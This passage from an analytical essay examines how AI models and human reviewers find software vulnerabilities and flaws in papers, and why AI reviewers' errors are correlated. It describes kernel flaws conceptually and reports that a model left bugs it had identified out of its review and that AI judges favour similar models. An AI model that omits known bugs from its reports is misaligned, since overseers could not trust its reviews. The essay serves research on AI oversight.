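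Sources may be wrong. Huang and colleagues point out that a claim can match its cited source even when the source is outdated or disputed, so DeepFact-Eval also searches the wider literature. A wider search does not help when the sources have copied an error from one another. If every account of the Eldham Bridge took the year 1931 from the same mistaken guidebook, a fact-checker would find plenty of support and CLAIRE would find no contradiction. To catch the error, someone would have to check the county's records from the time.

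## Security flaws: reading more or understanding more

A wrong date can stay in print for decades because nobody checks the original records, and a security flaw can survive as long in code that anyone can read. When an AI model finds such a flaw, it may have been the first to look closely at the code, or it may have understood something that earlier readers missed. A weaker evaluator that reads everything could also find the flaw in the first case, but probably not in the second.

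The question became a public dispute in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could fix important software before similar models became widely available. Its best-known finds were a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD, both operating systems.

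Later results varied by project. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that the Firefox team fixed 423 security bugs that April, of which Mythos had found 271. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one low-severity flaw. The model's severity ratings tend to be too high. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the model overrated the severity of 13 out of 27 findings and underrated one.

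A flaw's age does not show why people missed it. Semgrep's *Mythos* discusses the sceptical view that such software is known to be full of bugs and that nobody had wanted to pay for the search. It replies to a similar objection that people could have found these flaws but did not, and that an old bug is statistically harder to find than a new one. The Mythos model first ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, then worked down the list, running the software to check suspected bugs. A find could therefore come from good ranking, close reading or both.

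### An isolation test

An experiment can separate the two explanations. The experimenter gives a weaker model only the function (a named block of code) that contains the flaw and sees whether the model recognises the problem. If it does, the hard part was deciding where to look, and a cheap model could have found the flaw by reading every function in turn. If it doesn't, the original finder understood the code more deeply.

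The prompt must not describe the flaw, because that would supply some of the understanding the experiment is meant to measure. The weaker model should also receive the repaired function, because a model that labels all code vulnerable would otherwise get a perfect score.

When a model is given only the function containing the flaw, coverage is 100%, so its success rate is its detection rate. Dividing its success rate in an ordinary search by its detection rate gives a rough estimate of how often it examined that function closely enough. For example, if a model finds a flaw in 20% of ordinary searches and in 80% of trials where it is given only the function, it examined the function closely enough in about a quarter of the searches.

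### Small models and the Mythos flaws

Within two days of the announcement, Fort reported an experiment of this kind in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells AI-based detection and repair of security flaws. Eight small or inexpensive models each received the faulty function and a question about security, but had no tools and no access to the rest of the code.

The FreeBSD function copies network data into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it fits. All eight models detected this flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

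The OpenBSD flaw is subtler. Computers number the data they exchange, and the numbers eventually wrap round to zero, like a car's odometer. The code doesn't check one of these numbers properly, and because of the wraparound, a number far outside the expected range can pass two comparisons that should never both be true. GPT-OSS-120b, a larger model from the same family, explained the whole flaw, Kimi K2 explained part of it, and the other six models did not explain it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, described this code as robust.

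How well a model understood code also varied with the task. In another test, a short Java program appeared to put a user's input into a database command but discarded it. GPT-OSS-120b wrongly labeled the program vulnerable, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20b, which had failed on OpenBSD, correctly labeled it safe. Many larger commercial models also failed, although Fort first ran this test in 2025 and newer models pass it.

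After a reader reported that GPT-OSS-20b also flagged the repaired FreeBSD function as vulnerable, Fort ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the faulty function in all 18 runs and the repaired one in 12, so a warning was only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was there. For the repaired function, the models usually argued that a length could be negative, which the code's number type does not allow. GPT-OSS-120b did not flag the repaired function in any of its three runs, but three runs are too few to rule out even a high rate of false alarms.

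Flaws are rare in a full search, so false alarms could far outnumber real finds, as with fabricated citations. But the false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower than the two thirds for repaired functions, because those look almost the same as the faulty versions.

Critics also objected that Fort had done the hardest part of the models' search for them. Someone who already knew about the flaws had chosen the functions. The FreeBSD prompt explained that the length came from the network, and the OpenBSD prompt told models to consider wraparound. Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on what the models would do unaided, but replies that any good scanning system narrows the search before using a model to judge the code.

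AISLE has a commercial interest in showing that the system around a model matters more than the model, just as Anthropic has an interest in showing the opposite. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that nobody can tell how representative the published examples are without knowing the false-alarm rate of Mythos's unfiltered output. (Bruce Schneier reportedly advises AISLE.) The examples may also have been unusually easy, since Anthropic could describe in detail only flaws that developers had already fixed, and simple flaws are often the quickest to fix.

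### The same flaws without hints

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) removed the hints. Semgrep, which also sells code scanning, asked five models to find the vulnerability, first in the whole file and then in the function alone, with eight runs each. The table leaves out DeepSeek R1, which returned several empty answers. It counts FreeBSD runs in which the model's main finding was the right flaw, and OpenBSD runs in which the model identified all three parts of the flaw.

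| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The FreeBSD flaw was difficult almost entirely because it was hard to notice among the surrounding code. GPT-5.4 recognised it every time in isolation, but only a quarter of the time in the full 1,653-line file. The scoring is a little harsh on Opus, which named the right function in seven of its eight readings of the file, but only after reporting a different bug.

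The OpenBSD flaw was hard to identify even in isolation. Most models found that a check was missing and that the program could use a nonexistent record. Only 4 of the 40 runs, counting DeepSeek's, identified the wraparound that connects the two, and one of those concluded that the code was safe. Fort's prompt had supplied the idea of a wraparound, which most unaided runs missed, but most of Fort's small models still could not complete the argument.

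Two flaws are a small sample. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), from the blog "I've done some things", used nine that Mythos had found, all of which several models could identify when told where to look and what to look for. Given only the file, GPT-5.5 and two other models each found four of the nine. Flaws that involved several files were the hardest. The test relied mostly on one run per model and flaw. Because it also excluded flaws that models could not understand after an explanation, it is better evidence of how often models overlook flaws they can understand than of how many they cannot understand.

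### Reading a whole kernel

Fort's next experiment tested whether cheap models could find flaws without anyone choosing which code to check. *System Over Model* describes a scanner that sends every file through the same steps. A model writes notes on what the file does and where outside data enters, then uses worked examples to help it look for bugs. In further calls, the model challenges each suspected bug and can search the rest of the project for evidence.

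Six models found the known FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the file containing it, and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs on the repaired file. Three of these models had also taken part in the isolation test, where they detected the flaw in all nine runs and raised false alarms on the repaired code in four of nine. Here they detected it in six of nine runs and raised a false alarm in one of nine. The comparison is a little unfair to the scanner, which had to find the function first, but its score on the repaired file also leaves out any false alarms about other parts of the file.

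GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs with the scanner, but in two of eight when Semgrep had it simply read the same file. Some of this difference comes from scoring, because Semgrep counted a run as a success only if the flaw was the main finding. Some probably comes from the scanner's instructions, which direct the model towards this kind of memory error. Someone with security expertise wrote those instructions once, and the scanner applied them to every file.

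Fort then ran GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, over about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel. The scan took ten hours and produced hundreds of warnings. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and found several real bugs. The FreeBSD maintainer of the affected code confirmed one, and FreeBSD's security team was investigating another that had apparently been there for 26 years. The scan and all the related experiments cost less than $100.

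This is good evidence that cheap, exhaustive reading finds flaws that people have missed, but it does not measure what share of the existing flaws it finds. Fort expects the scanner to miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's more elaborate system found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort also does not report that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw again.

An independent tester got a much worse ratio of bugs to warnings. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* applied the scanner to about 50 FreeBSD files that included the known flaw. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, 30 warnings passed the scanner's checks. Only one described a real defect, and it was not the known flaw. The model missed the known flaw because it hallucinated a safety check. It identified the flaw in all 17 later attempts on that file, so the miss was due to chance rather than a lack of depth.

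At the same rate, the whole kernel would have produced about 21,000 warnings instead of hundreds. The model was different, and code that handles network data naturally draws more warnings, but the gap shows how much the work a scan creates depends on its filters. clearbluejar then had the same model check whether an outsider could reach each suspected fault, which cut the 30 warnings to five. When clearbluejar fed in the known flaw separately, this check kept it in all five trials.

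A strong model can also read at machine speed, so the case for a weaker one depends on the budget. Fort estimates that GPT-5.4-nano costs about a hundredth as much per token as Mythos, based on a guess at Mythos's price. If both models use the same number of tokens per file, the same money lets Mythos read only 1% of the code that the small model reads. If Mythos ranks the files well enough that this 1% contains 20% of the flaws, the small model finds as many flaws as Mythos when its detection rate is a fifth of Mythos's.

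### Bugs that cause no crash

The FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws both involve faulty memory handling, which tends to make a program crash. Logic bugs, such as the wrong discount in the earlier example, usually do not. Suppose a payroll site checks that an employee has logged in but not that the payslip they open is their own. The site displays the payslip normally, and only someone who knows the rule can tell that anything is wrong. Programmers call such a rule an *invariant* and often leave it unwritten.

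In December 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of four ways to find these bugs with a language model. In *agentic code review*, the model reads the code, identifies a possible bug and tests it. In an *informal correctness proof*, the model tries to show that the code always obeys its rules, and a step that fails may indicate a bug. The other two methods combine the model with older tools, fuzzing and *symbolic execution*. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values would lead the program to a particular result.

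Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports the results on 21 historical bugs, most of them in the database SQLite and a library for reading PNG images. The model received the unrepaired code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs. The model succeeded if an input produced different results in the repaired and unrepaired versions. It had to work out the invariant from the code in "blind" trials, while the researchers supplied the invariant in "informed" trials.

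| Method, with Claude Mythos 5 | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 found by reading; tool confirmed 2 |

The researchers attribute the simpler methods' success to the model's skill at inferring what code is meant to do, which lets it form and test hypotheses about bugs. Fuzzing for logic bugs needs a rule to test against, and working one out involves much of the work of a code review. But fuzzing found only one bug even with the rules supplied, so it probably also failed to generate the unusual inputs that expose these bugs. In symbolic execution, the model found more bugs by reading the code than the tool could confirm.

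Much of the difficulty lay in knowing the rule that the code broke. When the model was given the rule, code review found 20 bugs instead of 11, with the same model and code. This gain does not measure depth alone, because a rule about image colours, for instance, also suggests which part of the library to read. Still, a sentence or two from someone who knew the software was enough for the model to find most of the bugs it had missed. The informed trials used a very strong model, and a weaker one might know the rule and still fail to see where the code breaks it.

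In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. All three could read the same code, so most of the gain seems to come from deeper understanding, though stronger models may also choose better places to look. Newer models could have seen more of the fixes in training, so the researchers tested for this by asking about the bugs without showing the code.

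In *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, Faisal (2026) reports that informal proofs also exposed more than 100 new bugs in the Linux component that decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. An attempt to prove a safety guarantee of the Rust programming language produced a five-line program that breaks it. Rust experts checked the program before the researcher reported it.

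Experts can write down their reasoning as well as rules. WorkOS, a software company, found a serious flaw during a security review that people carried out with a frontier model. When the company later showed models the right part of the code and asked for security problems, the models missed the flaw. WorkOS then wrote the reasoning into the prompt, adding a more explicit step wherever a model went wrong, until frontier models found the flaw fairly reliably. The prompt was fitted to that one flaw, so this result does not show how well it works on others.

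A stronger model does not always find more logic bugs. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos came 15th of 17 in recall on flaws like the one in the payroll example, behind an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run. Semgrep cautions that Mythos ran inside a product set up to look for many kinds of flaw, and that its answers were graded by a different method.

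### Code that others had already searched

Breadth is a less likely explanation for new findings when other tools have already examined the code. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes such a case in radare2, a software analysis program maintained by pancake. The code had been through years of fuzzing and other automated checks, and pancake had fixed everything an OpenAI security tool found. Anthropic's scanner then reported 372 more flaws. pancake could reproduce every one and saw no false alarms, but gives much of the credit to the system around the scanner's model, Mythos. That system runs the program and confirms each crash, so the model's understanding explains only part of the gain.

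Mythos also misses flaws. In the discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort says AISLE's full system found six more in curl after the developers had fixed the ones Mythos reported. That system is far more elaborate than the scanner in the small-model experiments, so the result is not evidence that inexpensive scanning alone would find these flaws.

In these experiments, finding the FreeBSD flaw depended almost entirely on breadth, since nearly every model that looked at the right function recognised it. Finding the OpenBSD flaw depended mainly on depth, because most models missed it even when they looked at the right function. The logic bugs also required depth, but much of that was knowledge a person could write down for the model.

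## Repeated passes and several reviewers

A model that misses a flaw once may catch it on the next attempt, as happened with the FreeBSD flaw in clearbluejar's test. Machine readings are cheap enough to repeat, and a team can also ask several models to read the same work. An extra reading adds less if it tends to miss the same flaws as the earlier ones.

### Independent passes

Suppose an evaluator catches a certain flaw with probability *d* each time it reads the work. One pass misses the flaw with probability 1 − *d*. If the passes are independent, *k* of them all miss it with probability (1 − *d*)ᵏ, so

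chance that at least one of *k* passes finds the flaw = 1 − (1 − *d*)ᵏ

In the example of the thousand changes, the evaluator's detection rate was 0.6 for local slips, 0.2 for context flaws and 0 for purpose flaws. Five independent passes would find 99% of the local slips (1 − 0.4⁵) and 67% of the context flaws (1 − 0.8⁵).

| Passes | Local slips (of 60) | Context flaws (of 30) | Purpose flaws (of 10) | Total |
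|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 50.4 | 10.8 | 0 | 61.2 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 14.6 | 0 | 70.8 |
| 5 | 59.4 | 20.2 | 0 | 79.6 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 26.8 | 0 | 86.8 |

The second pass adds 19 flaws and the fifth adds about three. Five passes still find far more than the 50.9 flaws that the expert and a single pass find together. But the total can never exceed 90, because repeated passes never find the ten purpose flaws.

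Passes are fully correlated when they all find the same flaws. Five such passes find the same 42 flaws as one pass but take five times the work.

### Why the gains flatten

Real passes fall between these extremes, mainly because flaws of the same kind differ in how easy they are to spot. An average detection rate of 0.2 could mean that the evaluator has a one-in-five chance of catching each of the 30 context flaws, or that it always catches six of them and never catches the other 24. One pass finds six flaws on average in both cases, but five passes find about 20 in the first case and six in the second. If half of the flaws have a rate of 0.35 and half have a rate of 0.05, five passes find about 17. Putting an average rate into the formula therefore overstates the benefit of extra passes whenever detection rates differ between flaws.

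Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured this effect on 110 short Python programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. An AI auditor read each program along with its task description and visible tests. A single reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs on average, and at least one of eight readings flagged 30.0%. If each reading had a 10.7% chance of flagging any given program, eight readings would have flagged about 60%. The gains had shrunk by the eighth reading, but it still added 1.9 percentage points.

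Repeated readings by another auditor in the same study were almost fully correlated, so asking it again was almost useless. It ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, and its verdict varied between readings for only 3 of the 110 programs.

Using more models helped, up to a point. Twenty readings by three model families flagged 48.2% of the faulty programs, but forty readings by six families still missed 32 of the 110. Many of the misses may have come more from incomplete task descriptions than from careless reading. The first three families never flagged 57 programs, and two AI raters judged that in 44 of these the task description did not settle which result the hidden tests expected. A reader cannot recover a missing requirement by rereading the same text, although at least one reading flagged 43 of the 68 programs with such gaps. Dong made this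 classification after seeing the results, and one of the raters was the AI agent that had run the experiments.

Better instructions can raise the detection rate of a single reading. When Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to look for behaviour that the visible tests did not cover, a single reading flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs instead of 10. Both the extra readings and the new sentence also led to more flags on correct programs.

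*SWR-Bench* (2025) had a model merge several AI reviews of the same code change into one. Recall rose whether the reviews came from repeated runs of one model or from different models.

### Forty-five scientists compare the reviewers

Journals usually send a paper to several reviewers, so peer review allows a direct comparison between adding people and adding models. The most detailed evidence comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. The papers covered the physical, biological and health sciences, and each scientist rated criticisms of papers in their own subfield.

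The human criticisms came from the journals' official first-round reviews, with at most three reviewers per paper. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each worked as an agent that could open the manuscript, figures, supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web. The researchers blocked the publishers' sites so the agents could not look up the published reviews. They instructed the agents to make at most five criticisms per paper, all significant and supported by evidence.

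A scientist first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, the scientist rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, the scientist also judged whether the evidence was sufficient. The composite score is the share of criticisms that were correct, had the highest significance rating and had sufficient evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

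| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human reviewer is unlikely to be due to chance, but the other two models' composite scores were too close to that reviewer's to distinguish. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but made up for it because their correct criticisms were more often important. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be as good as or better than the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers.

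The composite depends heavily on the significance ratings, which are its least reliable part. On papers with two raters, they agreed on significance only 59.9% of the time. The AI reviews also had a distinctive format and the survey form labelled them as AI, so the scientists probably knew which ones they were reading.

About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms (margin of error 16% to 35%) had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper. The scientists rated 81.8% of these criticisms correct, and 48.1% met all three conditions of the composite, almost the same as the top-rated human's overall score.

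### Reading more files and judging the method

AI reviewers found some new criticisms in material that human reviewers seldom open. Authors had submitted code with 74% of the papers, in one case 8,285 files. In 28 written comments, the scientists praised an AI reviewer for inspecting the code. For example, GPT-5.2 compared an equation in a quantum physics paper with the authors' program and found that readers could not tell which of two versions the authors had run. The scientist who rated this criticism does not regularly check code because "it would consume a substantial amount of time". In another 15 comments, the scientists praised AI reviewers for catching mismatches between sections of a paper. Both are mainly advantages in breadth, because a specialist with enough time could have made the same comparisons.

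The scientists complained most often about the AI reviewers' judgement. They wrote 54 comments about reviewers not knowing what was normal in a field, and 46 about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. In one case, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper lacked enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The rating scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because the laboratory, CERN, keeps such material internally and does not expect authors to publish it. The model would not have learned about this practice by rereading the paper.

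Failures of coverage caused some complaints that look like poor judgement. In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that an AI reviewer had called something missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation. The researchers attribute such errors to the volume of material. An agent that has read more than it can hold replaces earlier text with a summary and loses details, which a log of the files it opened would not show.

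The scientists also saw depth in the AI reviewers' work. Their most frequent praise, in 45 comments, was for the reviewers' grasp of statistics and methods, and another 27 comments praised technical knowledge of the field. The scientists chose what to comment on, so these counts reflect which strengths and weaknesses stood out to them, not how often each occurred.

Comparing where reviewers criticised a paper with which problems they raised separates breadth from depth more directly. When a human reviewer criticised part of a paper, one AI reviewer criticised the same part in 64.2% of cases, and a second human did so in 43.8%. But the AI reviewer raised the same problem in only 27.1% of cases, barely more than the second human's 25.8%. Together, three AI reviewers criticised 83.0% of the parts the human had criticised and raised 46.3% of the same problems. They usually examined the same figure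 or method as the human but objected to something else, which may also have been valid.

### Overlap and the cap of five criticisms

The three AI reviewers raised the same criticisms as one another far more often than people did. The researchers paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper, and had a model judge whether the two made the same point. After correcting for the model's errors, they found a match in 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers, 3.4% of pairs from two people and 5.1% of pairs from a person and an AI reviewer.

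This overlap limits what a second or third AI reviewer can add. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the problems that a human reviewer had raised. The three AI reviewers together raised 46.3%, whereas the formula for repeated passes suggests they would have raised about 61% (1 − 0.73³) if they had been independent.

The researchers also simulated panels of three reviewers on 53 papers. Panels of three people made 25.8 criticisms per paper, including 11.5 that only one member raised. Panels of three AI reviewers made 12.7, including 3.1 that only one member raised. Of these single-reviewer criticisms, 3.9 per paper from the people and 1.8 from the AI reviewers also met the composite standard. Panels of two people and one AI reviewer matched the three people's 3.9 and gave authors fewer criticisms to read.

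This count excludes issues that more than one reviewer raised. The other 9.6 AI criticisms per paper presumably fall into groups of two or three that make the same point, so the AI panel raised perhaps six to eight different issues per paper. The same calculation gives sixteen to nineteen for the three people, still more than twice as many.

The cap of five may explain much of that difference. AI reviewers made 4.2 criticisms per paper on average, while people, who had no limit, made 8.8. The composite score ignores this difference because it is a percentage. Across all the papers, 544 ratings of the top-rated humans' criticisms met the composite standard, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. (Papers with two raters count twice in both figures.)

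A later test with GPT-5.4 suggests that the cap kept out good criticisms. When the researchers raised it from five to fifteen, the average review grew from 3.6 to 7.35 criticisms. Recall, here the share of the best human criticisms that also appeared in the review, rose from 26.6% to 42.3%. Precision stayed about the same, at 95.5% compared with 93.8%, although an AI rater, not a scientist, judged it.

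Code reviewers can also leave out bugs they have found. Caridad (2026), in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, reports that GPT-5.5 identified serious bugs while reasoning but omitted them from its review. Recall improved when Caridad asked for seven to ten comments. An evaluator that stops after a few comments therefore provides less breadth than intended.

It is harder to judge how the cap affects the overlap rates. Suppose two people each make nine criticisms and share three of them. There are 81 possible pairs, so the match rate is 3.7%. If the three shared criticisms are the most important ones and each person may submit only four, the rate rises to 3 of 16 pairs, or 19%. That increase would reproduce nearly the whole gap between people and AI reviewers. But if people agreed no more on important problems than on minor ones, a cap would not change their match rate.

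However, the human–AI pairs suggest that the cap is not the full explanation. At the reported rates, the criticisms of two AI reviewers matched about 3.7 times per paper, while those of an AI reviewer and a person matched about 1.9 times, even though the person's list was twice as long and offered twice as many chances of a match. The human–AI figure is uncertain, and one criticism can match several others, but the models seem to resemble one another in ways that short lists alone do not explain. A fairer test, which the study does not include, would ask people for their five most important criticisms or let all three models write longer reviews.

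A single AI reviewer can find many of a paper's flaws when it reports everything. In *PRISM* (2026), which pools the flaws found in a set of papers, the Reviewer2 system raised 64% of the critical flaws, while individual human reviews raised 31%. The pool presumably includes Reviewer2's own valid findings, which would raise its score.

### Correlated errors

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

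Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption behind this calculation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 versions of a program that programmers at two universities had written from one specification. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input much more often than independence predicts. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misstated what it did.

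Programmers can make the same mistake without copying from each other, because some inputs are hard for everyone. For example, two people who have never met may both overlook the overflow in the midpoint formula. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost used to be a major obstacle to writing many versions, and that language models have now lowered it enough for people to try again. The lower cost does not make the versions more independent.

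Measuring whether two language models make the same mistakes takes some care, since two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

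Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and they would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If the two models agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ 0.347, or 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

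Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge written answers, and the judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after a correction for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version of the test (51%, against 41%).

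These experiments measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and the models are now old. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. If the trend continues, a team that upgrades all its reviewers will raise each one's detection rate, but the errors they still miss will be more alike.

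Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) votes

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

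The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Human annotators' errors also overlap, but less. Across three sets of questions, the same formula gives between 4.0 and 5.8 votes for the annotators and between 2.2 and 2.5 for the models.

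Hard inputs explain little of the panel's shortfall, though they are a natural explanation for the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. By Kohli's main estimate, only about 7% of the shortfall came from items that people also found difficult. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly finds that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training does not remove the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that errors stay correlated even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

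However, reviewers who look for flaws can pool their findings instead of voting as judges do. A less accurate reviewer can make a majority vote worse, but it still adds to a pooled list if it notices something the others miss. The figure of 2.2 votes therefore does not mean that nine reviewers find only as much as two.

### Adding a different model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared pooling error lists from two models with pooling two lists from the same model. The test material was 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. A fresh session of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors. GPT-5.4 found 64, including 29 that Claude had missed, which brought their combined total to 85. A second Claude review added only eight errors to the first, for a total of 64.

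GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than a different one. On the 29 texts where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pair that found 85 errors was also among the best of the available combinations. Song could not check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's raw output.

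Even the two different models missed the same errors more often than they would have by chance. Independent reviewers who found 56 and 64 of the 150 errors would have both found about 24, for a total of 96 different errors, eleven more than the models found.

The gain from using a different model can also be small. Caridad's company, Greptile, which sells AI code review, tested two models on 1,000 code changes, half written by Claude Code and half by Codex. In the Claude-written changes, GPT-5.5 found 62.0% of the serious bugs and Claude Opus 4.7 found 60.0%. In the Codex-written changes, Opus found 53.7% and GPT-5.5 found 50.5%. Each model did slightly better than the other at reviewing the other's code, and each tended to miss the types of bug that it wrote most often. Caridad gives no margins of error, so gaps of two or three points may be due to chance.

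Adding more models does not help if every available model lacks the same knowledge. For example, three AI reviewers missed nearly all the concerns that people had raised about agents' instruction files. In that case, an expert who reads only a few changes may contribute more than a tenth model that reads them all.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

The overlap between reviewers' findings can also help estimate how many flaws remain. This method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked. Researchers introduced the method to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

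Suppose that one reviewer finds 30 flaws, a second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. If the 24 finds are 60% of all the flaws, there are 40 flaws in total:

estimated total = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18, or 36, so the estimate implies that four flaws remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first reviewer found it. Correlated errors break this assumption and make the estimate too low. If the work contains another 20 flaws that neither reviewer can recognise, the two lists stay the same and the estimate is still 40, but the true number of unseen flaws is 24.

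Even when passes are independent, the estimated total is too low if some flaws are easier to find than others. In the example of the thousand changes, two independent passes by the evaluator each find 42 flaws on average, 22.8 of them in common. That gives an estimated total of 42 × 42 ÷ 22.8, or about 77, but there are 100. The evaluator finds most of the easy local slips twice, so the work looks more thoroughly checked than it is.

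Song's experiment used 150 planted errors, so the estimate can be checked against the true total. The two reviews found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common, which implies a total of 102, with 17 still unfound. In fact, 65 were unfound. The automatic matching of findings to planted errors may explain some of the gap, but the estimate is too low, as expected when the reviews' findings are correlated.

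*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* also found that with fewer than four human inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) does not assume that reviewers miss flaws independently. But two reviewers' lists are not enough to estimate how strongly their misses are correlated, so this correction needs more reviewers or a batch of work with known flaws.

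The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on security and the other on documentation, they will share few findings even if each has found nearly everything in their own area.

The match rates from the Nature-family papers give very different estimates of how many criticisms a paper could receive. If each criticism matches at most one in the other review, the match rate is the number of shared criticisms divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. This is the reciprocal of the capture-recapture estimate, so dividing 1 by the match rate gives the estimated total. The result is about 29 possible criticisms per paper for pairs of human reviewers (1 ÷ 0.034) and about five for pairs of AI reviewers (1 ÷ 0.209). These are rough averages over very different papers, and the cap may have lowered the AI figure. Still, three people raised well over a dozen different points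 per paper, so five is far too low. A team that took agreement between its AI reviewers as a sign that few flaws remained would stop looking much too early.

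## Flaws that no written standard defines

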